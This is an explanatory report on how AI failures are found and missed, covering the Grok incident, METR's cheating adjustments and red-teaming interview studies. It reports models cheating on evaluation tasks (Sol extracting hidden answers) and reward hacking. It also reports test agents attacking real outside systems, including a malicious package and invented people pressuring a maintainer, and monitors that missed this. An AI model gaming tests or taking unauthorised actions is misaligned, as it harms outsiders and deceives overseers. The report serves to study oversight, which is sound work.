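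On the night of 7 July, xAI changed some of the code that prepares posts for its Grok chatbot, but not the model itself. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the change accidentally added a set of old instructions. The instructions were to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok added to it. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made some of its antisemitic remarks unprovoked. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

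xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. The next day, in a statement reported by CBS News, it credited X's millions of users with helping it find such problems quickly. They could do this because Grok's replies were public. In a private chat, each person would have seen only one conversation and might have taken it for an isolated oddity.

To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, and it identified three lines as responsible. Another possible cause is a deliberate change to Grok's published instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed them to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If this change contributed, part of the failure lay in how xAI tested its intended instructions, as well as in an accident that bypassed the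 tests. xAI could have separated the two causes by giving Grok the same posts with each set of instructions in turn. It gave no figures from the experiments it did run.

Under either explanation, results from before the July changes applied to a different system. xAI removed the old instructions, published the new system prompt and tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the posts. It also added monitoring and further checks before changes to the bot. Outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's own account. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, a day after the posts. More than a week later, Nolan (2025) reported that the company had published no system card and given no details of the internal evaluations it said it had run.

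OpenAI's emergency repair to GPT-4o, made late on a Sunday, was also a change to the model's instructions. Developers can remove or introduce a fault this way in minutes. If safety tests take a week and run only for new models, most such changes will reach the public untested.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, human reviewers excluded successes that the model had gained by cheating, which cut its measured time horizon from about 13 hours to about six, according to OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators.

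Under the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, disqualifying some successes can halve a model's estimated time horizon. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each one six times. For most tasks, it has also paid skilled people to do the same work and timed them. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds in six of ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, which puts its horizon a little above eight hours. If two of those successes were cheating, the rate falls to 40% and the horizon drops below eight hours. METR has few long tasks, so a few runs can shift the curve substantially, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

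Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. If a model cheats and the run isn't flagged, the run still counts as a success, which makes the six-hour estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR published its figure for GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026, the month after the model's release.

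How METR counted cheating mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
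| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Although reviewers had found the cheating, METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It instead relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

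The cheating was also evidence of how Sol tends to behave. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported similar incidents inside the company, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. A lower count could mean that a model misbehaves less or that testing misses more of its misbehaviour, and a developer would have to plant known faults to find out which.

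### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported four sets of incidents in which models under test had harmed or threatened people who had no part in the testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, and within a day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

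All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the anti-hacking filters used in the released versions, as is usual in such capability tests.

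| Claude model | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
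| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and both had also failed to detect the intrusion.

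The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident sooner, though also by luck. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access open so that the models could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. The testers started reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring on the exercise itself.

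The institute then combined automated scanning with manual analysis by experts and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and another member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. These two outsiders, who did not know about the safety test, were the most effective human reviewers in this case. The institute found no resulting real-world harm but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided.

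On the day the institute published its report, OpenAI disclosed another case from tests with Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional one. The company Opus 4.7 attacked also shared its name with a fictional one.

The same features make a capability test both informative and dangerous. Testers remove the safeguards, set very hard tasks and repeat them many times, often with models whose abilities nobody yet knows. In some of the institute's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. That may have pushed it towards forbidden ones, although other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. A developer can accept such risks for its own computers,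 but the owners of the attacked systems had not agreed to them.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. To publish quickly, the company left the search to an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) dates that incident to January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

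Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts alone. At two minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 170 years, and a record of a 30-hour run takes much longer than two minutes to read. Human reviewers can study the few cases left after the earlier stages, but they won't see any important ones that those stages filtered out.

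Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that damaged something inside its own test environment.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors give a further reason for caution. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage and severe recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the monitor also treated it as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Claude also did the second stage of the large search, and a model that relies on another model's account of its actions can make the same mistake.

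Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation and appeared to believe it. They withdrew this explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

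The reruns also weakened the most encouraging result in the July report, that the internal research model had stopped attacking when it realised its target was real. Anthropic had taken this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but in most of the reruns the same model kept attacking. A reviewer who reads only one transcript may therefore not see how a model usually behaves.

### New rules for dangerous tests

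Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. When the tests resumed, Anthropic had a program that blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Testers must isolate the environment and check it before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the run live. They must state in the prompt what the model may attack, and should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say there is no internet, which may be false.

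AISI drew similar conclusions. Its testers must now justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring, as well as checks that a task can be solved as intended. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Containment protects outsiders during a test but doesn't change the model's tendencies. To test for those tendencies, Anthropic added exercises that imitate the incidents, including one whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what they would do to a real target.

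Some of the new protections rely on people to respond to alerts, and Anthropic has found that people sometimes respond wrongly. It suspects that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, contributed to the incidents. Its automated monitors had flagged some of these environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the models kept training in them for longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for when a reviewer may dismiss a flag.

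### Which failures become public

The Grok case came to light because Grok made its remarks in public, and the ChatGPT case because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. One of the institute's agents happened to use a network that set off an alarm. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. If a chatbot told the son in the warfarin case to double his father's dose, and the father bled, the family might never connect the two, and nobody would report it.

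Case reports also can't supply a failure rate for ordinary use. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. In its July report, Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is more than 1,900 times the second, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. AISI ran a single exercise with the internet always open. Some of its agents reused accounts and material left by earlier agents, so the ten runs were not independent. Anthropic's total included every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to.

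Faults that people catch before release leave much less of a public record. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They recognised this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the training environments. Anthropic described this in a few sentences of its August post on the hacking incidents. If the behaviour had survived until release, it might have led to a case report as long as the one on GPT-4o. Developers also choose which of their successes to publish, so outsiders can't tell from published cases whether human review usually works.

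A developer could learn more from its own records. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its May 2025 account. If it had recorded how uneasy its testers felt about every update, including the ones that caused no trouble, it would have had at least a rough idea of how seriously to take their unease in April.

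## Interviews and workshops: how testers describe their work

Developers write most case reports and rarely explain in them who objected or why a warning went no further, but researchers can ask the testers. Interviews help explain why a company departs from its published procedure, for example because a manager wanted the test to end early. They can't show how many faults a test missed, since testers can describe only the faults they know about. Company staff are also hard to recruit. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) invited 16 people from industry to an interview, and three agreed.

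### The people who write the test prompts

A study published in April 2026 examined people who make or reuse sets of prompts for attacking language models. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. One participant described the field as about a year and a half old, so some of the interviews probably date from around 2024.

Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged their work by its attack success rate and by how much of the space it covered. The other two saw it as detecting unwanted content defined beforehand. Participants often did not specify who would be harmed.

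The ten who reused existing prompts also adopted their definitions of harm. One chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another removed 100 prompts from a public set because he disagreed with its view of copyright. A team writing prompts about social stigmas kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. These choices may be sensible, but anyone who later reports a failure rate on such prompts is relying on those choices, perhaps without knowing it.

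Nineteen participants worked only with single prompts, not conversations. None had done red teaming with a specialist from outside computer science, although one pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. A team like this would have had no pharmacist to ask about the warfarin answer.

### Trust in human judgement

Most participants trusted people more than automated graders to decide whether an answer was harmful. They thought people noticed nuances that programs missed, and one complained that a language model could give the same prompt different scores. But only eight reported using any human evaluation. Reviewers are hard to recruit, and one participant's competition had produced more than two million interactions.

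Most participants reported no particular criteria for choosing reviewers. Some relied on students or colleagues. One hired anonymous workers online and worried that they would rush to earn more. Another said his reviewers had graduate degrees and good English, but these qualifications are weak evidence that they could recognise a dangerous drug dose.

One participant wanted researchers to test automated judges before relying on them. Human reviewers need the same check, since even psychiatrists who had practised with a shared guide disagreed widely. The interviews suggest why researchers seldom run such checks, as many participants valued new attack techniques most and treated evaluation as a step to get through. This fits Wan and Alvarado Garcia's 2026 review, in which most of the published papers examined used no human annotation. The same researchers led both studies, but the review counted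 what papers contained and did not rely on anyone's memory.

### Late tests and short deadlines

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Testing usually began after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would mean expensive rework. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defending team should win. Another contractor's team got into a weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. Managers ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

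Companies can find it hard to add safeguards after a test and may skip this step in their eagerness to release, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). This discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator draws on interviews with experts and firms.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, published by the research institute Data & Society in 2025, draws on interviews that Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues held with 26 people, mostly in 2023. Most of the practitioners thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other checks, when the product and its uses were clear. One said her team did it only for major releases because testing every variation would cost too much and slow down experiments. The drawback of testing late is that problems turn up when managers least want to hear about them.

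Ofcom estimated that a fictional first exercise, testing one chatbot for content about eating disorders, would take 12 people and 143 person-days. If the stages followed one another, they would take 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks, before any repairs. That is most of the ten weeks between Anthropic's versions 5.1 and 5.2. An experienced team with existing tests would be faster and could examine several harms at once, but time was still short in 2026. Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, lasted three days.

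### Scope, expertise and narrow prompts

CSET (2025) summarises its December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. Participants agreed that red teaming had no established best practices. People often used the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", and most exercises tested a model in isolation from the products built on it. Ofcom had found no industry standards five months earlier, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) described a continuing lack of consensus on scope, structure and criteria.

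Written guidance has since improved, for example in OpenAI's playbook of May 2026. Feffer and colleagues found vague instructions in their 2026 review, but these came from earlier exercises, so they don't show whether practice has improved too.

CSET also warned that the goals of an exercise may not match the testers' expertise. Singh and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about which expertise was missing. A specialist in AI governance complained that companies recruited people off the street with no training in testing. A doctor who also works on machine learning wanted more doctors, because a model can do well on medical exam questions and still fail in practice. A student from a small town in India found a weakness when she asked about her town and the model gave only a general reply. By 2026 the largest developers were recruiting specialists for at least some risks, as Anthropic did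 for its biology exercises. The lack of outside expertise that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found may therefore be more typical of academic work.

Some instructions leave testers little room to use their expertise. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed belonged to a team of four that checked a social media bot against a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond the list. A tester of a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop explained such minimal checks by saying that the company aimed to be the second least compliant, because regulators would go after the worst. China's national standard also requires human review, so a team that only checks words falls well short of the standard.

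Lists help testers cover known harms. A practitioner in the study by Singh and colleagues valued them for this, but noticed that testers kept returning to the listed problems even when told to look further. Familiarity with a model can have a similar effect. One of the Chinese researchers thought that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model would look for faults where the training led them to expect some, and become less creative.

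An expert told Ofcom that a company is less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to reach, because ordinary users don't behave that way. This is a reasonable way to set priorities for accidental harm in short chats, but it offers poor protection against determined attackers and for distressed people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Findings that go nowhere

Companies rarely told the outside testers in the Data & Society study what they had done with the testers' findings. One tester heard that his prompts might be used to update the safety filters, but never learned whether they were. Some contractors decided not to tell the company about a safety issue because they might want to write about it later and feared breaking their confidentiality agreements.

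Even inside a company, a finding may not reach someone who can act on it. A researcher who trained models told Singh and colleagues that she could change a model's training data but could not see or control what customers did with the model. The people closer to those customers had more power to prevent harm but knew less about how to do it.

Low rank makes testers easier to overrule. In one government project described to Ren and colleagues, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The accounts come from a small group in one country, some of whom were recruited through other participants, and large American developers may work differently. Still, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its expert testers' unease.

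Reviewers sometimes keep a problem from being caught, as when Anthropic's staff dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments. Interviews are unlikely to uncover many such cases, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a warning may never find out, and one who does has little reason to mention it.

### Violent and sexual material

One person told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. This is an unmeasured impression, but if it is right, long exposure also makes the test worse, because tired reviewers miss more.

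Red teamers write prompts as well as read the model's answers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that the writing carries its own risk. A tester may have to write as a white supremacist to find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda. In earlier interviews and press accounts, testers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

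Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to explain why a conversation with a program could have such effects. Participants who gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The experiment makes the risk plausible but can't show how many testers suffer lasting harm. Red teamers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about their tasks.

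*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, so most of the numbers come from content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), a survey, 34.4% of moderators had seen child sexual abuse material, and 28.7% saw something they found distressing every day. An analysis of roughly 130 people compared scores in the group with daily exposure with those in two less exposed groups.

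| Measure | Daily exposure compared with weekly or monthly | Daily exposure compared with less often |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 4.49 points higher (95% interval 0.59 to 8.38) | 4.68 points higher (1.09 to 8.27) |
| Secondary trauma | 8.68 points higher (2.49 to 14.87) | 8.90 points higher (3.19 to 14.60) |

Wellbeing did not differ significantly. The study calls the pattern a dose–response effect, but the two less exposed groups were only about 0.2 points apart on each measure, so the main difference seems to be between moderators exposed daily and the rest. If daily exposure causes the distress, rotating reviewers so that nobody sees the worst material every day could help. But distress may also raise reported exposure, because the survey counted material that moderators found distressing, and someone who is already anxious will probably find more material distressing.

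### Protections and their costs

Rotation can also just move the harm to someone else. A woman in the study by Ren and colleagues said her company gradually gave all its testing for pornography to women, after men complained that the work affected their health and sex lives. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to leave. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. One therapy-app company arranged counsellors, but for distressed users who were helping to test the product.

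Companies have tried several ways to protect testers. Snap and the security firm HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to see them. Anthropic set up online spaces where its red teamers could talk to one another, and OpenAI's guidance recommends mental health support. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* also lists warnings, breaks, mood monitoring and the right to opt out or choose topics.

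These descriptions of what companies do or could do include no comparison between protected and unprotected testers. Research on related jobs helps only partly. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, surveyed 500 people in and around the US criminal justice system to find which personal and workplace factors might reduce harm. Such a survey can link a factor to better health but can't show that the factor caused it. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. Improvement among participants in such a programme could come from the training, from getting used to the work, or from the most distressed people leaving.

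Some protections can also weaken the test. A reviewer may miss a detail in a blurred image, and a subject goes untested if everyone opts out of it. Automated classifiers could spare people much of the viewing, but one of the Chinese researchers pointed out that someone first has to label the harmful material used to train the classifiers.
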